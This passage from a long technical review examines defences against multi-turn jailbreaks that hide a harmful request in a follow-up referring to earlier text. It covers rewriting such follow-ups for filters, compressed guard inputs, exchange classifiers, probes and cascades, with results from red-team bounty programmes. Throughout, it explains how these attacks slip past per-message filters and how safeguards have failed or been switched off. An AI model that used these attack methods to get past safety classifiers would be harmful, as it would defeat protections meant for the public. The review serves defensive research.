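of the requests, provided that the outcomes are independent once the request is fixed. Clustering can only lower this figure. The model-by-model rates of 19%, 32%, 53% and 5% give an average ceiling of 44%, so at least 8 of the original 25 points remain after the correction.

The advantage varies widely between models. On GPT-4o, two single-message attempts could reach a success rate of at most 78%, which is higher than the two-round attack's 58%. Their ceiling is also slightly higher than the two-round attack's rate on Qwen-2-72B. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ceiling is only 10%, compared with 59% for the two-round attack. The multi-turn form seems to have mattered most for the model that best resisted the single-message attack, though the two attacks differ in more than their number of turns.

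### Results on current models

Developers' own reports are the main source of multi-turn results on models from 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers could read the model's answers and change their strategy over several turns. The test left out the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI adds in production, so it measured the model's own resistance.

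OpenAI counts a success for the model only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attempts:

defender success(n) = 1 − attack success within n attempts.

On this scale, the 2024 average of 91.75% after 20 attempts would be a defender success rate of 8.25%. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise particular attacks. However, the results are not broken down to show implicit reference separately.

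Another test in the card is closer to the problem of hidden meaning. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal a harmful intent, but a single message typically doesn't. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of these test sets. The model has to infer the user's intent from scattered signs, which is related to resolving a reference but not the same. In the film club, this would be like noticing from several remarks that a member wants to spoil the film for a friend.

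OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement within one area of misuse, but the figure covers the whole set and does not isolate requests that refer to earlier text.

Anthropic's results for recent Claude models are more mixed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, with fewer failed and borderline responses in a new test on election integrity. In conversations about reducing harm, its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

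The tests also change between releases. In its June report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it had updated its multi-turn evaluations to keep up with new threats and adversarial behaviour. The updates make the tests more relevant, but scores in older reports may come from easier conversations.

None of these results for 2026 models measures implicit reference separately. A model's overall score could improve even if it became more vulnerable to implicit reference. If such follow-ups made up 5% of a test and their success rate rose from 10% to 60%, the overall attack success rate would rise by only 2.5 percentage points, and a small improvement against the other attacks could cancel that out.

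## Restating the conversation so that a filter can judge it

A per-message filter misses the film-club follow-up because that message doesn't name its subject. The most direct fix is to replace the reference with what it refers to, then run the filter, unchanged, on the result.

The method comes from research on answering questions in conversation. A system trained on complete questions has trouble answering one like "Did she have any other children?" For *Can You Unpack That?*, Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber (2019) paid crowdworkers to rewrite such questions so that each made sense alone. The resulting dataset, CANARD, contains 40,527 questions. In a conversation about Anna Vissi, the question above became "Did Anna Vissi have any other children than her daughter Sofia?" The daughter's name comes from the previous answer, so whoever rewrites the question has to read both sides of the conversation.

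Elgohary and colleagues call a stand-alone rewrite of a question valid if a correct answer to the rewrite is also a correct answer to the original question in its conversation. A similar rule works for safety. Let r(oₜ) be a stand-alone version of the newest message, written from the conversation so far. The filter then computes f(r(oₜ)) instead of f(uₜ), and the rewrite is valid if the right verdict on it is also the right verdict on the message in context.

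Many messages need restating. *CoQAR* (2022) reports that the creators of CoQA, a collection of conversational questions, estimated that 70% of its questions make no sense without earlier turns. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) cites a similar 2019 result: Su and colleagues found references or omissions in more than 70% of utterances in 2,000 Chinese conversations. Su and colleagues' rewriter also helped two live chatbots detect what users wanted. An operator whose chatbot already rewrites messages for this purpose could send the rewritten text to its safety filter too.

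### From follow-up to verdict in four steps

The system first has to detect that a message depends on context, and looking for pronouns is not enough. When Elgohary and colleagues replaced the first pronoun in each question with the topic of the conversation, only about a third of the results came close to the human rewrites. *On the Robustness of Question Rewriting Systems to Questions of Varying Hardness* (2023) lists other edits that people make, such as expanding a bare "why?" or spelling out what "else" excludes. The film-club follow-up has no pronoun either, but it shows that it depends on context by mentioning a third part without containing a document.

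Rewriting every message would avoid this step, but it can introduce errors. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026), which used rewriting to help models solve problems, found that some rewrites turned correct answers into wrong ones, and that leaving short, clear questions unchanged reduced these errors. A safety system can't use length to decide what to rewrite, though, because a short message like "longer, please" can't be understood without the earlier messages.

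The second step is to find the antecedent. In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) built a rewriter for checking facts in dialogue. One model proposes up to ten earlier phrases that a pronoun might refer to, and a second model picks one. The system deliberately skips "this" and "that", and it would not help with "the third part", which refers to a passage. A safety rewriter would have to find the essay, work out how it is divided and select the right part.

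Next comes the writing. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) gives this job to a "mediator", a language model that turns a whole transcript into one complete request. For the film club, a mediator could plausibly produce any of these:

| Stand-alone request | Effect on the filter |
|---|---|
| Lengthen the third part of the essay on *The Night Ferry* | It learns the title but not what the part is about |
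| Write more about guilt in *The Night Ferry*, including how the final scene changes the audience's view of one passenger | It can see that a spoiler is likely |
| Reveal which passenger is the murderer | It blocks something the member did not ask for |

The fourth step, classification, is the filter's usual task, but the rewrite has already determined much of the verdict. The first version would be the same if the third part were about music, so the filter would again receive the same input from a harmful conversation and a harmless one. The third version would lead the filter to block a member who only liked the passage on guilt. The second version is the most useful because it includes the content of the passage without guessing at a motive.

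Many filters were trained on single requests, so they may judge a rewritten conversation better than the full history, even though the rewrite contains no more information. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021) found a similar effect in question answering, where models trained only on stand-alone questions did well on test questions that people had rewritten to stand alone, but poorly on the original questions.

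Extra text can also lead a guard model to the wrong verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compares the verdicts of five guard models on 6,795 harmful queries with and without harmless retrieved documents. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes went from right to wrong. A single document was enough to cause most of the effect. The rate may differ for chat histories, because an essay that a follow-up asks the model to extend is more relevant than a retrieved article. A developer could also train the guard on conversations, as *UniGuard* (2026) does with generated dialogues whose correct label depends on all the turns.

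### Two tests of restating for safety

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) used query rewriting in a safety filter, which to their knowledge was untested. Their Structure Rewriting Guardrail asks a model to restate an unusual input as a plain English instruction without answering it. The chat model then receives the restatement. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, it answers the original input, so a poor restatement can cause a wrong verdict but does not affect the answer to a request that passes.

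They tested it on GPT-4o with requests spread over several images, using two types of attack that had worked especially well against that model. They compared it with NeMo Guardrails, an existing toolkit.

| System | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| With the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |

The rewriting guardrail stopped about as many attacks as NeMo and blocked far fewer harmless requests, although the harmless set began with only 90 instructions. Broomfield and colleagues also studied attacks over several turns in the same paper, but they did not test the guardrail on them. Assembling pieces of one request is easier than finding a passage in a model's own essay, since the pieces are all in the input and belong together. The result supports the idea of translating a request into a form that safety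 training covers well, but it provides little evidence about resolving references.

Yu and colleagues tried a method closer to reference resolution in 2024. They told ChatGLM3 and Mistral to identify the references in the last question of each CoSafe dialogue, rewrite the question and then answer it. They compared this with the system prompt that asks for safe answers.

| Model | Method | Harmful answers | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
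|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | None | 13.5% | 7.99 |
| ChatGLM3 | Safety system prompt | 9.1% | 7.53 |
| ChatGLM3 | Identify and rewrite | 9.7% | 7.32 |
| Mistral | None | 15.3% | 8.41 |
| Mistral | Safety system prompt | 10.4% | 7.69 |
| Mistral | Identify and rewrite | 12.9% | 7.55 |

Rewriting helped both models, but less than the plain instruction to be safe. For ChatGLM3, the two methods differ by 0.6 percentage points, or about 8 answers in 1,400, which could be chance. For Mistral, the difference is about 35 answers.

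The experiment had no separate filter. The same model rewrote the question and answered it, and nothing required it to judge the rewritten version first. A model with weak refusal training could restate a harmful question accurately and still answer it. Yu and colleagues also do not report how often the rewrites were correct, so readers cannot tell whether a failure came from a bad rewrite or a bad decision about whether to answer.

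They attribute the lower helpfulness scores to refusals. Refusing is often the right response to CoSafe's harmful questions, so the scores do not measure how much helpfulness ordinary users would lose. The limit of 256 tokens per answer may also have affected the rewriting method. If the intermediate steps counted towards that limit, the model had less room for the answer itself, which would reduce both harm and helpfulness.

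### Defensive M2S and the missing assistant

A guard model needs more compute to read long conversations, and *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) tries to reduce that compute by compressing the input. M2S, short for "multi-turn to single-turn", copies the user's messages word for word into a bulleted list, a numbered list or something that looks like program code, and discards everything the assistant wrote. It does not resolve references. The guard model then learns to label the compressed conversations as safe or unsafe.

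Kim trained three guard models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 779 conversations. About half of the conversations were harmful, and they averaged 10.6 user turns. The main test used 2,037 dialogues from SafeDialBench. Kim measured recall, the share of harmful conversations that a guard flags, and averaged it over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like list |
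|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Only one of the nine compressed versions, Qwen3Guard with bullets, beat the same model's full-conversation version, and it is the paper's main result. It read 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231, a reduction of 94.6%, and its recall rose by 38.9 points. But the full-conversation version of Qwen3Guard scored exactly 54.9% in all three runs, while every other setting varied, so something may have gone wrong with that baseline. Changing bullets to numbers lowered the same model's score by 60 points, which makes it hard to believe that the guard was responding mainly to the meaning of the messages.

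Recall alone also can't show that a guard is good, because a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Kim reports false positives only for LlamaGuard on a smaller set of 195 conversations. On that set, LlamaGuard with the bulleted version caught 98.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged one of 93 harmless conversations. It caught 24.1% on SafeDialBench, so the smaller test is a poor guide to how well the method detects other attacks.

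The training figures look even more favourable, at 169,153 tokens for the compressed version and 15.7 million for the full one. With n turns, U tokens per user message and R per answer, Kim counts

full cost = [n(n+1)/2 · U + n(n−1)/2 · R] + n(n+1)/2 · (U + R),

compressed cost ≈ n · U.

The bracket is the number of tokens used to have a model write the assistant's answers, since some attack collections contain only the user's side. The last term is the number used to train on the conversation as it stood after every turn. For ten turns with 100 tokens per message, the full method uses 21,000 tokens and the compressed method uses 1,000. But a developer who already had the answers and trained once on each complete conversation would use 2,000. In this example, most of the saving comes from not generating answers or training after every turn, and much less comes from shortening the text.

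When a request refers implicitly to the assistant's answer, the compression removes the text the guard needs to interpret it. The film-club conversation shrinks to the request for an essay and the request for a longer third part. The version with the part about music shrinks to the same two lines, so the guard has to give both the same verdict. It could distinguish them only if the member's first request had already described the third part.

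Kim leaves out the assistant's answers because, in Kim's view, harmful intent is mainly in the user's messages, and answers add many tokens but little safety information. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites some support from ordinary chat, where Huang and colleagues found that omitting all the assistant's earlier turns sometimes did not reduce the quality of the conversation. However, a follow-up about "the third part" of an answer can't be understood without that answer. Kim acknowledges this risk under "Loss of Context", giving the example of an assistant that has begun to comply.

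SafeDialBench is unlikely to expose this weakness, because the subjects its reference attacks point to may well still appear in the user's messages. Kim also gives no separate results for those attacks. A less drastic compression could keep the user's messages and quote only the passage the last message refers to. That would save most of the tokens in a long chat, but the system would again have to find the passage.

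### Where a restatement can fail

To judge a follow-up this way, the system has to detect that it refers to something earlier, identify what it refers to, restate it explicitly, and classify the restatement. An error at any step can let a harmful request through. If each step were right 95% of the time, with independent errors, and any error led to a miss, the system would catch 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of harmful follow-ups.

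The best documented rewriting error is choosing the wrong antecedent. One model trained on CANARD put "Copa America" where the context called for Argentina, and it dropped two of the three book titles that a question referred to as "those 3". *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation* (2026) describes a rewriter that mixed up two threads in a conversation with several speakers and inserted a tool that the speaker had not meant. A safety filter that reads a rewrite with such an error would judge a different request from the one the user made.

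Park and Zubiaga measured how such mistakes affect the next component. They scored their fact-checker with macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and averages over the possible verdicts. Replacing pronouns lowered the score of the whole system from 22.60 to 20.73, even though it helped the system find relevant evidence. They then added a gate that accepts a rewrite only if

0.4 · e + 0.2 · sim + 0.4 · (1 − c) ≥ 0.70.

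Here e is the probability that the rewrite and the original in context imply each other, using the lower of the values for the two directions. The probability that they contradict each other is c, using the higher of the two values, and sim is the similarity of their wording. A rewrite with one wrong name might have a sim of 0.9 but an e and c of only 0.3 each, which gives 0.58, so it is rejected. With the gate, the score rose to 23.22, slightly above the 22.60 for the original claims.

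When the gate rejects a rewrite, the fact-checking system uses the original claim. That is sensible there but wrong for a safety filter, because the original would be the follow-up message that the filter could not judge on its own. A safety system should check the full conversation or wait and check the answer.

Park and Zubiaga also asked a 14-billion-parameter model to do all the editing at once. Even with the correct evidence supplied, the fact-checker's score fell from 61.09 to 56.93, and the gate accepted fewer than 1% of these rewrites. Newer models may well do better, but a fluent restatement can still be inaccurate. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models restating patients' accounts preserved 96% of the facts in one style of narration but only 84% and 81% in two others, and sometimes invented details. A safety filter can miss a harmful request if the restatement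 loses a fact, or flag a harmless one if it invents a fact.

The rewriter may also soften the request or refuse to write it. Stating a harmful follow-up explicitly can trigger the rewriter's refusal training, much as newer models often declined to prepare Wu and colleagues' test requests. If the rewriter returns an apology, a filter that receives only the apology will probably classify it as harmless. Broomfield and colleagues' published procedure has no separate step for this case. A builder should therefore record a refusal by the rewriter as its own outcome and send the conversation to another check rather than block it automatically, since the rewriter may have refused a harmless request.

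Rewriting also adds delay. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), which describes a method for rewriting questions in several languages to improve reasoning, reports a median of 4.2 seconds per query and a mean of 4.7 when queries run one at a time. If 70% of messages needed a rewrite and each took the mean time, the average delay would be about 3.3 seconds per message. A simpler rewriter would be faster, and the chat model could start its answer before the filter's verdict arrived if the application held the text back until then.

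Generating any text before a verdict takes much more computation than producing only a label. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained one guard to write out its reasoning and a small one to return only a label, using the same data. The small guard used about a hundredth of the computation, and a controlled comparison showed no gain in accuracy from the reasoning. This does not settle the value of rewriting, because a rewrite, unlike reasoning, gives a per-message filter text that it didn't already have. But to justify the extra computation, rewriting should have to outperform a small guard that reads the conversation directly.

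Restating a request is harder when the earlier answer is long. In a report with numbered chapters and numbered lists inside them, "the third part" could mean several passages. The system could write one request for each reading and block the message if any looked unsafe, but the extra checks would add false alarms, as they do in Erase-and-Check. Quoting every candidate passage in a single request avoids the repeated checks but gives the filter a long text again. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant may do best to ask which part the user means.

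A safety team can find out whether the rewriter or the filter is at fault by borrowing a test from *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?* (2020), which compared a system's results on original questions, machine rewrites and human rewrites. The team would give its filter all three versions of each follow-up, from both harmful and harmless conversations. If the filter catches the human rewrite of a harmful follow-up but misses the machine rewrite, the rewriter needs work. If it misses both, better rewriting won't help, and the filter itself needs work.

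Even a perfect rewrite describes only what the user asked for, and an input filter has to judge it before the answer exists.

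## Judging each answer together with its request

An exchange classifier judges the answer together with its request, so it doesn't have to predict what the model will write. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic first built a system with separate input and output checks, paid people to attack it, and then replaced the two checks with one that reads the request and answer together.

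### From two classifiers to one

Sharma and colleagues described the first system in January 2025. Its name comes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples for each category, and these were then translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, developers can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers.

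One classifier checked the input and the other checked the output. On a sample of prompts from the paid attackers, the attack success rate was about 14% with only the model's refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. But this prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for any product, and a later version refused far less often.

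Further testing showed that the separate checks missed harm that was spread over several segments of text or could be recognized only when read with the input. Sharma and colleagues reported this in a second paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as first authors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the two checks with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its request.

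The exchange classifier first judges the prompt by itself, as an input classifier would. While the model writes, the classifier scores the growing answer in batches of tokens, together with the text that led to it. If c is the context the classifier receives and r₁ to r_k are the first k tokens of the answer, its scores are

s₀ = f(c) and s_k = f(c, r₁, …, r_k).

The system blocks the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. Rereading the whole prompt for every batch would take a lot of compute, so the classifier keeps the results of its earlier processing and runs only on the new tokens.

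In the film club, a request for a longer third part would get a low s₀, and the first sentences about guilt would also score low. If the assistant then wrote that the purser killed the captain, the score should rise and the answer should stop there. A member who only wanted more on the theme would get the whole passage.

The researchers used their standard input classifier unchanged as an exchange classifier because they found that it already worked well in that role.

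### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the designs, the researchers offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of details found in answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

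Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the system with separate classifiers, over 695,000 queries. They found 2 in the exchange classifier, over 226,000 queries. The rates per thousand queries are

13 / 695 ≈ 0.0187 and 2 / 226 ≈ 0.0088.

The older system's rate is about 2.1 times the exchange classifier's. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts "by more than half", which is true of the observed rates. But one more discovery against the exchange classifier would have reduced the ratio to 1.4, and one fewer would have doubled it to 4.2.

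An interval shows the uncertainty better. Suppose that discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. With 2 observed events, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.24 to 7.22. At an expected 0.24, two or more events would have a probability of only 2.5%, and at 7.22, so would two or fewer. Dividing by 226 gives an approximate 95% interval for the rate:

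0.0011 to 0.032 per thousand queries.

The true rate could therefore be as low as about a seventeenth of the older system's observed rate or as high as 1.7 times that rate. Comparing the two counts directly gives weak evidence that the new design is better. If both systems were equally hard to break and 15 discoveries fell at random over the 921,000 queries, two or fewer would fall on the exchange classifier about 25% of the time.

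Two later versions of the exchange design went through similar tests. The first put a classifier that takes less compute in front, an arrangement called a cascade, and the second used the model's internal activations.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
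| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.032 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with activations | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Each of the last three intervals includes the older system's observed rate. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities over 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the older one, the 21 discoveries would split at least this favourably to them about 4.5% of the time. So the evidence is stronger for the exchange designs as a group than for the exchange classifier alone.

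Pooling the results mixes systems that differ in more than their use of context. From the cascade onwards, the researchers used newer classifiers, replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave attackers sample questions with the grading lists. The last two changes probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement.

The intervals are also too narrow because queries are not independent trials. An attacker may spend thousands of queries developing one jailbreak, and a single skilled person may find several. The number of queries also depends partly on the classifier under test, because the researchers counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

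The first two systems also used classifiers of different sizes, which makes it hard to tell how much the added context helped. The older system checked outputs with a small internal model, while the new one used a classifier based on the larger Claude Haiku 3.5. The 2025 paper had found that larger classifiers catch more attacks, so some of the improvement may come from the larger classifier. A third system, with a Haiku-sized classifier that read only the output, would have separated the two effects.

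The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers expect this difference to matter little because their earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A higher refusal rate is also unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and the exchange classifier refused less of Anthropic's own traffic than the older system did.

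The time that attackers needed also suggests, as the counts do, that the exchange classifier is harder to break, but this evidence rests on even less data. Four attacks on the older system obtained harmful answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, so the 100-hour attack may have been unusually slow.

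### Reading everything without the full cost

The exchange classifier used a larger model to read every answer, so it took about 50% more compute to run than the two classifiers it replaced. The 2025 version of the older design had already added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chat model.

The cascade saves money by giving most exchanges only a quick check. A cheap first-stage classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second one. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first escalates a share e, the average cost is

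c₁ + e · c₂.

The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If c₂ is the compute the second classifier uses per exchange, the average for the two stages together is 0.33 · c₂ + 0.10 · c₂, or 0.43 · c₂. The first stage accounts for 77% of that.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, mainly because its second-stage classifier was newer and ran more efficiently. Those changes alone would have cut compute by a factor of 3, and the two-stage arrangement cut it by a further factor of 1.8.

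A first stage can afford many false alarms, because each one only sends a harmless exchange for a second reading. Missed attacks are more serious, since the second classifier never reads what the first one lets through. If d₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and d₂ the share of those that the second stage blocks, the cascade blocks

d₁ · d₂

of the total. With both at 95%, it would block about 90%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks they had collected in earlier testing.

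Since most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, they next looked for something cheaper to put there. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reuses the chat model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

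Here ψ_t contains the activations at token t, and w and b are learned in training. The chat model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

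Training a probe to score an answer while the model writes it is harder than training it to judge a finished one, because the label covers the whole exchange but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two film-club answers begin with the same paragraph about guilt, and only one goes on to name the murderer. If all tokens counted equally, training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it breaks the rule.

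The researchers solved this in two steps. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted each position by how strongly the probe suspected harm there:

a_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score at token t. A position with a score of −3 counts about 148 times less than one with a score of 2, because e⁵ is about 148. The probe can therefore treat the opening paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, even if the answer later names the murderer. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, so training discourages it strongly.

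The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers. It beat the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost matched the second, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The attackers had not worked against this probe, so the test does not measure how well it would resist people trying to defeat it.

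Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone. These two agreed with each other less often about which exchanges were suspicious than the two ordinary classifiers did, so each could make up for some of the other's errors. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for testing, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

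In the final system, the probe reads all exchanges and escalates about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. For those, the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

This arrangement uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to compute.

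### The final system's refusals and attacks

Sharma and colleagues ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its verdicts without acting on them. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as a drop of 87% from the first generation. A flagged query in real traffic may be harmful, so 0.05% is not strictly a false positive rate. The 87% drop is relative to the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper, a figure that came from different classifiers and a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 2026 paper's own version of the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop from that version is about a third.

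The plain exchange classifier and the first cascade had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. The final version's main achievement is therefore its low compute use, which makes it practical to check every answer in context.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks obtained answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. This is encouraging, but the bounty programme did not include everyone capable of finding such an attack. The researchers acknowledge that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

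### Would it catch the film-club follow-up?

An exchange classifier avoids the limit on per-message input filters because it also reads the answer. For the film-club follow-up, most of the benefit comes from reading the answer rather than from pairing it with the request, since "Please make the third part longer" does little to explain a passage that names the purser. Pairing them helps when the request defines words or symbols that the answer uses.

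The earlier essay can matter more than the follow-up itself. Suppose the essay introduced one passenger as the man in cabin nine, and the longer version says only that "he did it". The follow-up doesn't say who "he" is, so a classifier with only the second exchange would read about an unidentified man. It could identify the passenger only if it also had the first answer. The context c therefore has to include the earlier turns:

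c = (u₁, y₁, u₂), rather than c = u₂ alone.

Sharma and colleagues write that the exchange classifier judges an answer in its "full conversational context". They do not report an experiment that varies how many earlier turns it reads, so the benefit of the history is unmeasured. If a builder copies the design but sends only the newest request and answer, the classifier would lack some of the context required to interpret a follow-up. Compressing the history to save money could have the same effect if it drops the assistant's essay.

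The tests were also not designed to measure implicit reference. Attackers in the 2025 programme tried gradual conversations and divided requests, among many other techniques, but neither paper gives separate success rates for these two. The counting rule also favours attacks that work on many questions, so a two-stage request that obtained harmful answers to five of the eight questions would not count as a high-risk vulnerability.

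The tests are also limited by their subject, because classifiers trained to recognise help with weapons of mass destruction won't block fraud or harassment. They don't cover most of the categories of harm that Wu and colleagues tested. An operator could write a constitution for other categories, but the rates found for weapons might not carry over, because the boundary between allowed and forbidden text may be less clear and ordinary traffic may contain many more borderline cases.

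Implicit reference could be easier to detect than the attacks that defeated the older classifiers. Those attacks often disguised the answer, which also made the model less accurate. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. In an implicit reference attack, the request for a longer section normally produces plain text, which a classifier can read without decoding. But the attacker gets an answer without that loss of accuracy, so each success may be more harmful.

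Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a simple classifier of a model's activations rated the same harmful answer as less harmful after a gradual conversation than after a direct request. If Anthropic's probe reacted the same way, a harmful follow-up might never reach the second stage. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. That could be true even if the probe has this weakness, since a conversation might weaken the internal signal without anybody trying to manipulate it.

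Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifiers on plain single exchanges, whereas Anthropic's training data included jailbreak attempts, so Anthropic's probe may be less affected. To find out, a tester could present the same harmful answers to the probe after a direct request and after two rounds with an implicit reference, then compare the share that the probe escalates in each case. The tester could not tell from the final refusal rate alone which stage had missed the harmful answers that got through.

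### Failures and adjustments since then

Outside evidence since the first paper shows that the classifiers can fail. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, but doesn't specify the version. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It does not test whether an exchange classifier is better than separate ones.

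A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how hard it can be to agree on what counts as a failure. According to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government believed it had found a way around the model's safeguards using a request that resembled ordinary software maintenance. Anthropic replied that the demonstration found only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also detect. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but conceded that no developer can currently offer perfect resistance.

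*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restored access, it had added a classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only one known technique. Anthropic also says it gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless.

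The choice of margin can change the number of blocked requests by far more than the difference between 0.038% and 0.050%. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and new training data reduced these diversions by about 85%. An exchange classifier's refusal rate therefore also depends on how much harmless text the operator is prepared to block.

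In the most serious lapse, which was unrelated to what a classifier can understand, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the affected conversations later without going back to the transcripts.

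Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 from other sources. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

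The 2026 paper warned that faults in the surrounding software can be as effective as a jailbreak. To check for such faults, an operator can instruct the classifier to block a harmless test phrase, then regularly send that phrase through every route people use to reach the model. The operator can then use the paired film-club conversations to check whether the classifier also receives the earlier messages.

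## Scoring risk over a whole conversation

In the film club example, a conversation-level detector would process the request for an essay, the essay and the request for a longer third part before classifying the conversation. Research groups published four methods for doing this between April and October 2026. Many of the attacks these methods were meant to catch escalate over five or more rounds, so it is uncertain how well they would work on a conversation with only two.

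### From a dialogue to a verdict

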